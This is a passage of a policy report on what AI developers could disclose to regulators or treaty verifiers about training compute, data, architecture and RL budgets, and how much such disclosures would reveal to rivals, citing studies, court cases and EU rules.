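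The middle row is more realistic than the last. Part of the remaining variation comes from how individual models interact with particular tests. Zhang and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on one benchmark and 48% on another, while the next-best versions of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but the version's name, Benchmaxx, suggests it was tuned to do well on benchmarks. An honestly reported multiplier would not predict scores like these, and a verifier should not want a multiplier that does.

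Specialisation causes a similar problem. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the hardest MATH questions, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had focused on mathematics. A multiplier measured on general knowledge would not reflect this, so a treaty concerned with a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, would need a multiplier for that skill.

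An unchecked multiplier from a developer with a reason to lie can also leave the verifier worse off than no multiplier. If the developer understates its multiplier tenfold and the verifier believes it, the error is a full decade, compared with 0.63 decades if the verifier knew nothing about the multiplier.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers kept the training methods nearly constant from small models to large ones. It used each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. In principle, a checker could therefore train a few small models with the developer's recipe and a few with a public baseline, then measure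 the distance between the two lines.

The lines may not be parallel, though. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute for three generations of Llama models, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. They could not explain why the last was so much lower. If slopes differ this much, the checker would have to test several sizes and would also need the recipe itself.

### Which other fields help

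The release date helps a great deal and reveals no secret, since it is already public. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. At the sixfold rate, a verifier who ignored a one-year difference in date would be off by 0.78 orders of magnitude, more than the error from not knowing a model's individual multiplier. A regulator could reasonably also ask when training finished, because companies sometimes delay releasing a model.

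The best evidence on data mixture and architecture comes from *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the design of 92 open models that had only been pretrained, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and trained a program to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. They first gave it only parameter and token counts, then added other facts, such as the shares of web pages, code and books in the data. The figures below are average errors in percentage points. The "no facts" column shows the error from always guessing the median score.

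| Benchmark | No facts | Parameters and tokens | Plus data and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Across all the benchmarks, the additional facts cut the error by 3 to 28%. Parameter and token counts provide nearly all the predictive power for general knowledge, but much less for programming, where the share of code in the data matters. Liu and colleagues found that models with more than about 20 to 25% code did better on programming and worse on ordinary language. They then trained small models on different mixtures and largely confirmed the pattern.

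Architecture contributed little apart from the dimensions that determine a model's size. The choice of normalisation layer or position encoding sometimes had a minor effect. A declaration could therefore leave out most architectural detail with little loss of accuracy. This holds only for the ordinary dense designs in the sample, because Liu and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A verifier would at least have to know that a model was of this type, or the formula $6ND$ would give the wrong compute.

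The 41-fold gap suggests that recipes differ greatly, so facts about the recipe should improve predictions by more than these modest gains. One reason they don't is that Liu and colleagues left out post-training, where developers can differ a great deal. Another is probably that the shares of web, code and books are too coarse. Two developers can each report 20% code when one used carefully filtered and tested programs and the other used whatever it could download. If so, a list of ingredients has to be very detailed, and therefore very revealing, to help much with prediction.

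A declaration should also say whether the developer trained the model on another model's answers. This practice, loosely called distillation, lets a small model benefit from the compute used to train the other model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained using its R1 model. They needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

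The extra training adds little to a compute figure. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough. By the usual formula, one pass over them with a model of 32 billion parameters takes $6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^9)$, or about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which is about a five-thousandth of the $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. None of the seven fields described earlier would directly show that a model had been trained this way. A yes-or-no answer with the name of the teacher model would, and it would give away little. Developers might still resist, because the teacher's owner may forbid training on its outputs.

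Some of the "secret sauce" may be compute used to train a teacher model. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, but their regression counts only the compute used to train the student.

### How far to trust the figures

The 41-fold gap is partly an artefact of bad data. Outsiders guessed the compute of the largest proprietary models, and Mertens and colleagues often had to assign a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. Any mistake in the compute appears as a difference in efficiency. Honest declarations would remove those mistakes, so a verifier who received them might do better than the 0.63 decades assumed above, though how much better is unknown.

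Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.AI, and compute remained the main driver. Without those models, the best model in the last period was DeepSeek V3, at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP and 73.2%. It leads Llama 2 70B by 1.8 in log-odds, and its additional compute accounts for about 1.5 of that.

All of the arithmetic also depends on one test. Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its overall capability index and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. A score on a typical benchmark is therefore a fair guide to general ability, but a verifier who picked a poor one would be misled. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum, because large differences in capability then produce small differences in score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists several on which the strongest models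 are nearing the maximum, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam.

Compute also predicts some abilities much better than others. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above $10^{24}$ FLOP each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on MATH, but with far more scatter on MATH. Among frontier models, Zhang and colleagues found a clear rise with compute on GPQA Diamond and no pattern on MATH or practice papers for a mathematics competition. A declaration of pretraining compute would have been nearly useless for predicting which of those models was best at mathematics.

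### Reasoning models and the RL budget

Mathematics is also where RL has changed models most. The statistics mostly exclude reasoning models, which developers train with heavy RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1. When they put them back, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress there. Denain left out o1 and many other top models because nobody had a compute estimate for them.

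The limited evidence suggests that total compute predicts the capability of reasoning models badly. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Developers had started using more RL and more computation per answer at about the same time, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

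RL compute can grow a lot without changing total training compute much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used RL compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If a developer multiplied that RL compute by ten, the total would rise from 103.75% of pretraining compute to 137.5%, an increase of about a third, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. If the developer reported total compute in bands one order of magnitude wide, there would be only about a one in eight chance that the declaration changed. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports a more than tenfold rise in RL compute from o1 to o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. RL compute therefore needs its own field, though a rounded figure would do.

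To interpret that figure, a verifier would need a curve relating RL compute to score. Researchers have fitted both an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, and the straight part of that curve, on which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both fit existing runs almost perfectly. Their predictions for longer runs were reliable up to about twice the compute of those runs in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. OpenAI, by contrast, predicted GPT-4's pretraining error from models with a ten-thousandth of its compute.

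The ceiling is a further difficulty because it depends on the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that performance levels off at different heights under different methods. Two developers with identical RL budgets could therefore end up with models of quite different ability, for reasons neither would want to disclose.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a more hopeful result in a simpler setting. They trained small models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games and then used RL to improve them on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL they fitted

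$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, $L$ is the model's prediction error after pretraining, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference level. The function $g$ gives the benefit of each tenfold increase in RL compute. This benefit grew mainly with the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and slightly with the number of parameters $N$. Models with a lower pretraining error almost always solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. A smaller experiment with a billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

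The prediction error $L$ could be a very useful field. It measures how well pretraining worked without revealing the developer's methods, so it acts much like an efficiency multiplier for that stage. A checker could measure it directly by running the model on text the developer had never seen. Developers split text into tokens differently, so they would have to report the error per character to make it comparable. But Shen and colleagues used one design and one RL method throughout, and their largest budgets were a few hundred thousand times smaller than a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

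A reasoning model does better when it can compute for longer, so even a perfect prediction of what training produced would leave its score uncertain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that frontier models improved on seven hard benchmarks when given a larger budget for answering. With the usual published budgets, models performed considerably below what they could achieve on research mathematics and cyber-security tasks, but the shortfall was much smaller on software engineering. A verifier who wants to know the most a model could do in cyber-security would have to set a large answering budget before comparing any prediction with a test.

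## What rivals gain from a disclosed recipe: expert judgement, market record and extraction experiments

A rival's gain from seeing a developer's recipe has an upper limit. Suppose developer A has compute $C_A$ and efficiency multiplier $m_A$, while its rival B has $C_B$ and $m_B$. If A disclosed its whole recipe and B copied it perfectly, A's lead in effective compute would shrink from

$$\frac{m_A C_A}{m_B C_B} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

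A would lose its advantage in skill but keep its advantage in chips. A starts with ten times the compute and three times the multiplier, so its lead would shrink from thirtyfold to tenfold. At the slope Cunningham and colleagues estimated, its lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would fall from about 22 points to 15.

Real rivals copy imperfectly, and they already know part of what a declaration would tell them, so the actual loss should be smaller.

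### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The most detailed expert study is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines what it would take to stop outsiders from acquiring a developer's techniques and know-how. Its definition of these covers most of a training recipe, including architecture, training methods, RL and ways of selecting data, but excludes compute, raw datasets and the finished weights.

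The RAND team consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security, ten at a meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The specialists judged which methods of theft were feasible for attackers of different strengths and which defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed defences were too weak or too strong. It catalogued 44 attack methods and defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the one before.

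| Level | Attacker | Main protection for the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | ordinary good security |
| 2 | one skilled hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | teams share research only with those who need it |
| 3 | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | formal compartments, with logged transfers between them |
| 4 | a hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | separate encryption for each compartment |
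| 5 | a thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | separate buildings, and staff who know only one compartment |

Six of the 44 methods are new since RAND's earlier study of stolen weights, mostly because people can carry an idea in their heads or see it on a screen. They include coaxing a researcher into talking, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists worried most about human sources and thought even the weakest attacker could exploit some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

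Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Participants said that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A leading model's weights are far harder to steal because they probably take up several terabytes.

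Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point in 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, referring to "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the American government for help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to choose a large number. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, has less of a commercial interest. She said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that such secrets often amount to a few sentences, which researchers frequently carry from one employer to the next.

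RAND's study is limited evidence about declarations. The specialists rated how easily someone could steal an idea, and the RAND team deliberately did not estimate what a theft would cost. The examples in its appendix, which include the transformer, reinforcement learning from human feedback, FlashAttention and a method for filtering web text, are all published techniques. They show that important ideas have often been short, but nobody can list today's secrets to check whether they are short too.

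Some kinds of partial disclosure may protect less than they appear to. A developer that answers "what is new in your architecture?" in one vague sentence may already have given away the idea. Rivals can also infer an idea from declared numbers. One of RAND's examples is the Chinchilla result, named after a Google DeepMind model, which showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text for the compute they had. GPT-3 saw about 1.7 tokens per parameter. The same compute could have trained a model of 55 billion parameters on 950 billion tokens, or about 17 per parameter. People at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly knew of the result before DeepMind published it. If either company had declared exact token and parameter counts at the time, any rival could have divided one by the other and seen the change. Reporting both in tenfold bands would have hidden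 it, because the ratio would then have been uncertain by up to a hundredfold.

A declaration also creates another place from which the secret can be stolen. If a developer protects its recipe at level 4 and files a copy with a regulator whose office is at level 2, a thief will target the regulator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate a way of sharing less with an invented company, where a researcher who chooses training data asks how a secret recipe's efficiency varies with the data mix. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, someone who knows the recipe writes a summary that answers only the question asked, and the company logs the transfer. A verifier asking how much capability to expect from a given run is in much the same position as that researcher, but must also consider whether the summary is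 true.

### A lead of two and a half months

Buck, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts a much lower value on inside knowledge. Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares a job at a leading AI company with a crystal ball that shows what you would otherwise know some months from now. Buck considers the two equally useful when the crystal ball sees about 2.5 months ahead. Employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer, though Buck would like someone to survey them properly.

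Buck ranks architecture and algorithms as the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind safety practices and early knowledge of what new models can do. Buck's main argument is that AI companies have few important technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Buck lists exceptions, including the Chinchilla result and OpenAI's early work on training models to reason with RL.

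The 2.5 months measure how much the information would help someone make AI go well if they already hear a good deal from friends in the industry. A commercial rival would care much less about another company's safety practices and much more about its training methods, so Buck's ranking probably doesn't hold for one. A rival may also have its own sources, since Buck says that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors and that the best gossip about one company often comes from friends at another.

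The argument about open models is more relevant to declarations, and readers of Buck's post challenged it. One had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more leaked between companies than to open developers. That reader could not reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models, and suggested that distillation might explain more of the open models' performance than Buck implied, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much. Another reader thought the gap looks smaller than it is because open developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks. Buck acknowledges in a footnote that open developers have probably trained on closed models' outputs a good deal, which would make their own methods look better than they are.

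A third reply, which applies directly to declarations, is that reading about experiments teaches less than choosing and running them. A rival that received a complete recipe would know what had worked for someone else, but not what had failed or why, and would find it harder to adapt the recipe to a different model.

Amodei's $100 million and Buck's 2.5 months are compatible. RAND researchers estimate that algorithmic progress roughly triples effective compute each year. At that rate, a rival that received 2.5 months of progress would gain a factor of $3^{2.5/12} \approx 1.26$, so it would need about 20% less compute for the same result. That would save about $100 million on a $500 million training budget. Buck didn't mean months of algorithmic progress, so the calculation shows only that a short lead can be worth a great deal of money when training runs are this large.

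### Imitating o1 and learning from DeepSeek

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best-known case of rivals catching up with a secret method. By Buck's account, OpenAI had the method by November 2023 and kept it quiet until it released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI reports that several developers followed within months of o1's release, some using several times less training compute.

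None of the rivals had OpenAI's recipe, so something else must have helped. Epoch AI suggests a "four minute mile" effect, named for the runners who broke that barrier after someone had shown it was possible. Once a developer knows an approach works, it can commit staff and chips it would not have risked before. Other explanations fit the dates equally well. Rivals could use o1 and study its answers, and some had probably been working on similar ideas already. One commenter on Buck's post wrote that people inside a company often work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

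If the four-minute-mile explanation is even partly right, the RL budget is more sensitive than it looks. If OpenAI had been required to publish its RL compute in early 2024, in bands a factor of ten wide, a sudden jump of one or two bands would have shown rivals where to look months before o1 appeared, even though it revealed nothing about the method. After the release, the same figure would have added very little to what they already knew.

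DeepSeek published much of its recipe itself. Its papers and models gave others GRPO, an RL method used in several of the studies described earlier, and MLA, a form of attention that needs less memory. After R1 came out, several other Chinese developers released their models' weights, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

A recipe is valuable because it is expensive to find. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek used that hardware for many things, so the difference is not simply the price of the recipe. But it suggests that a rival who copies the recipe could avoid costs much larger than the cost of the final run.

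But copying does not seem to remove those costs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with relatively little compute, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. If published recipes were enough, they could have skipped most of this work. A recipe tuned for one developer's chips, data and model size may need a lot of adjustment to work for another. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving.

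Outside language models, a small academic team similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Seven months is a substantial lead, but companies usually hope to protect a trade secret for much longer.

Developers with little compute can also try to invent better methods than the leaders have. Epoch AI doubts that this will let them catch up. Limited compute pushes them to be efficient, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Many of the biggest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

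Epoch AI argues that if a technique makes every developer twice as efficient, one with ten times the compute still has a tenfold lead. The leaders can also read what DeepSeek publishes and apply it to far more chips. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in compute, and considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so disclosing its recipe would probably weaken its position less against them than against OpenAI, which has comparable resources. Among developers with similar compute, the recipe accounts for most of the difference.

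### Copying the answers instead

A rival can also improve its model without learning the recipe. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Epoch AI's scores for these models show how much ability distillation transfers. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
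|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B after distillation | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B after distillation | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B after distillation | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B after distillation | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student lost about ten points on AIME, while the smallest lost more than 50. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, scores began to fall at larger student sizes, and even the largest student was more than nine points behind its teacher. Small students kept most of the teacher's ability to solve standard mathematics problems but much less of its other abilities.

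Epoch AI looked for signs that distillation also works across a broader range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using six times fewer training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are another rough guide. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do considerably worse on some tests. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

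Rivals seem to think distilling a competitor's model is worth the effort. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic had identified more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, as attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to distil its models. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, made that judgement itself. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Toner thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and notes that it can replace only some stages of training. Developers still seem to need their own large-scale RL for models to reason across many kinds of task.

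Distillation weakens a developer's case for withholding its recipe once the model is on sale, because anyone with an account can already gain some of the recipe's benefit by training on the model's outputs. The case is much stronger for a model that the developer uses only internally. Outsiders cannot query such a model, so a declaration might be the only way for a rival to learn anything about it. Regulators and treaty bodies also have the fewest other sources of information about these models.

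### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Outsiders can sometimes work out a field of a declaration from the product, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. A developer loses nothing by declaring a field that outsiders can work out this way. They may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace.

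A model with fewer active parameters usually produces text faster, so its speed gives a rough idea of its size. Epoch AI used this to conclude that OpenAI's mini models plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the originals. The estimate is only relative, and a developer can skew it by using faster chips or serving fewer customers at once.

In some cases, mathematics allows a more exact measurement. In its last step, a language model takes an internal list of $h$ numbers, $x$, and multiplies it by a fixed table $W$ to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary:

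$$s = W x$$

If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, each prompt yields 100,000 scores, all computed from only $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's width. However many prompts someone tries, at most $h$ of the resulting score lists can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. A person who could see enough complete lists could therefore find $h$ by counting the independent ones, without access to the weights. The method depends on a service that returns detailed scores, so a developer can make it much harder by returning only text or adding noise.

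A model's width alone does not determine its parameter count. A standard transformer with $L$ layers and width $h$ has roughly $12 L h^2$ parameters. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, which gives about 174 billion, close to the published figure. An outsider who knew only the width could not have distinguished GPT-3 from a model with 48 layers and half as many parameters.

Something similar applies to the data mixture, through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many developers build theirs by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore records which pairs were most common. Suppose one pair of characters appears 30 times per thousand in English prose and 5 times in computer code, while another appears 10 times in prose and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer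 merged the second pair before the first, the share $s$ of code in the sample must satisfy

$$10(1-s) + 40s \;\ge\; 30(1-s) + 5s$$

so $s$ is at least 36%. Each later merge adds another condition, and a tokenizer has tens of thousands of them, so together they could pin down the shares closely. The estimate describes the text on which the developer built the tokenizer, which may differ from the text on which it trained the model. A developer may also keep one tokenizer for several generations of models. And the method only separates kinds of text that differ in their character patterns, such as languages or code, so it cannot show how carefully the developer filtered them.

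These methods can recover a model's width, its approximate size and the approximate mix of its training data. Liu and colleagues' results on predicting benchmark scores suggest that facts at this level of detail improve a verifier's predictions modestly but usefully. A developer whose service already exposes these facts has little reason to refuse to declare them. The methods do not recover the filtering rules, the RL tasks or the training tricks, which are what a rival would pay for.

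### Suing over a stolen recipe

Developers whose recipes leak can sue, and more of them are doing so. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other intellectual-property protection for AI.

xAI's suit against OpenAI comes closest to a dispute over a training recipe. In September 2025 xAI claimed that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code related to the chatbot Grok. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and dismissed a revised version for good on 15 June. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that Li had revealed any in a presentation during recruitment.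 According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

The court therefore never had to decide whether a stolen secret had ended up in a model. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects proof of use to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen data-filtering rule makes a model somewhat better, but so would a rule the rival had invented itself. Proving which one the rival used would probably require its training records, which are the same kind of secret.

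The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over alleged theft of trade secrets and that OpenAI countersued in November. That dispute concerns hardware and the hiring of staff, so it offers little evidence about training recipes, though it too involves an employee who changed companies.

Prosecutors have had more success when someone copied files. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under America's Economic Espionage Act, for taking large volumes of confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner also described two thefts by outsiders. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how it develops its technology, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies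 training data to leading American developers.

These cases involve employees, hackers and contractors, and none involves a declaration to a regulator. They could support either side. A developer can say that a secret is hard to recover once it is out, so the company should not have to hand over another copy. A regulator can reply that employees already take the same secrets to competitors, so one well-guarded filing would add little risk. This reply is stronger for facts that hundreds of engineers know than for a technique known only to one small team.

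### Which fields to guard, and for how long

Toner would resolve the conflict by asking developers for different information. Toner lists what governments most need to know about frontier models, including test results, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, and how far developers are using AI to automate their own research, and points out that these overlap very little with trade secrets. This works when the government can trust the tests, but it doesn't help a treaty body that has to judge a training run before it is finished, or a rival state with no access to the model. They still need training details, so it matters which details quickly lose their value as trade secrets.

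One way to estimate how long a technique stays valuable is to ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same saving. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a technique that improves it by a factor $m$ is worth

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \ \text{months}$$

The table uses RAND's threefold annual improvement and the fourfold fall in cost that Amodei gave in 2025.

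| Improvement from the technique | Months of progress at 3× a year | Months of progress at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3 | 2 |
| 2-fold | 8 | 6 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 25 | 20 |

A one-year delay before publication would therefore be long enough for a technique that triples efficiency but much too short for one that improves it tenfold. It might also be too short for smaller improvements. The disclosed technique may still be useful to a rival after $T$ months, because the rival can often combine it with improvements it has made in the meantime. However, the o1 episode suggests that rivals sometimes rediscover a large improvement in much less time than the formula gives.

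The delay could depend on the declared multiplier. A developer that claimed a larger multiplier would get a longer delay, but it would also raise its effective compute and perhaps take on more legal duties. That would at least partly discourage both exaggeration and understatement.

The next table ranks the fields from most to least sensitive, listing details and summary figures separately where their sensitivity differs. The ranking is an inference from the evidence above, since RAND's specialists did not rate individual fields and the estimates of decay come from a few episodes.

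| Field | Sensitivity | When its value to a rival falls |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture: sources, filters and methods | very high | slowly, because developers reuse them for several generations |
| Architecture: new mechanisms | high | when someone publishes or rediscovers them, which takes months to years |
| RL budget: tasks and methods | high | within months of a release, for the general approach; more slowly for the tasks |
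| RL budget: compute figure | high before release, low afterwards | on release |
| Data mixture: broad shares | moderate | gradually, and sooner if the tokenizer reveals them |
| Token and parameter counts | low to moderate | when others adopt the same ratio; the parameter count matters for pricing until the developer withdraws the model |
| Efficiency multiplier: the figure alone | low to moderate | as ordinary progress overtakes it |
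| Total compute | low | when the rival has planned its next run |

Data methods rank first mainly because of how developers behave. Companies that release their weights reveal the architecture to anyone who downloads the model, yet Buck notes that they still keep their data mixes secret. Buck does not think those mixes matter much for safety, but the companies evidently think they matter for competition. Developers also withhold total compute, as Islam and Zaman found, although a rival would learn very little from it about how to build a model. They may do so more because of legal thresholds or because they don't want to reveal their costs.

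Delayed publication works best for the RL compute figure. A regulator could receive it immediately and publish it when the model is released, since a rival can then learn most of what the figure implies by using the model. Total compute and banded token counts hardly need a delay. Even a two-year delay would not protect filtering rules that a developer has kept for three generations of models, because publishing the oldest version would reveal its current method.

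## Disclosure laws in force and the court challenge to California's

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have written four sets of rules on which parts of a training recipe developers must disclose, and to whom. Two require public summaries of training data, one requires a confidential file that regulators can request, and one requires public safety reports from which developers may remove trade secrets. The lawmakers were concerned mainly with copyright, consumers and catastrophic accidents, so the results are of little use for predicting capability. But they do show how developers respond to a legal duty to disclose. Several of the largest complied in very general terms, and one sued.

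### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training and applies to free, open models as well as commercial ones.

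Developers begin by ticking a size band for each modality, or kind of content.

| Modality | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

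Rivals and verifiers learn almost nothing from these bands. The middle text band roughly doubles the error in a predicted score, and the top band is worse for the strongest models because it has no upper limit. Meta and DeepSeek reported training Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, respectively, on about 15 trillion tokens each, so both models would fall in the top band. But Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters on each token, while V3 used about 37 billion. The formula $6ND$ gives about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Llama and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for V3, an elevenfold difference that the form would not show.

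The reported size also differs from $D$ in that formula, because developers measure the collection after cleaning it and before training on it, whereas $D$ counts a token every time the model processes it. A developer that went through the same data three times instead of once would triple its training compute, but its summary would not change.

The Commission asks for more or less detail depending on where the data came from.

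| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | name and link for each one above 3% of the public data in its modality; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | whether it has any, and in which modalities |
| Other private datasets | names, if the public already knows them; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it scraped | crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
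| Its users' data | whether it used any, and from which products |
| Output of other AI models | the name of any model on the market that it used, and some information about others |

The logic is sensible because naming a public dataset reveals little, and rightsholders who sold a licence already know about it. Small companies may list fewer domains.

The domain list probably reveals the most to a rival. Web text is concentrated on large sites, so the top tenth of domains is likely to account for most of what a developer scraped. A competitor could look through the list for sources it had missed. The last row is the most useful for prediction because readers can easily see from it that a model may be more capable than they would predict from its compute. However, the developer does not have to say how much of the training data the other model produced.

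The Commission deliberately left out everything else that would help predict a model's capability. Its template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, but the Commission excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model" from that description. Those practices are the filtering rules that a rival would most like to copy.

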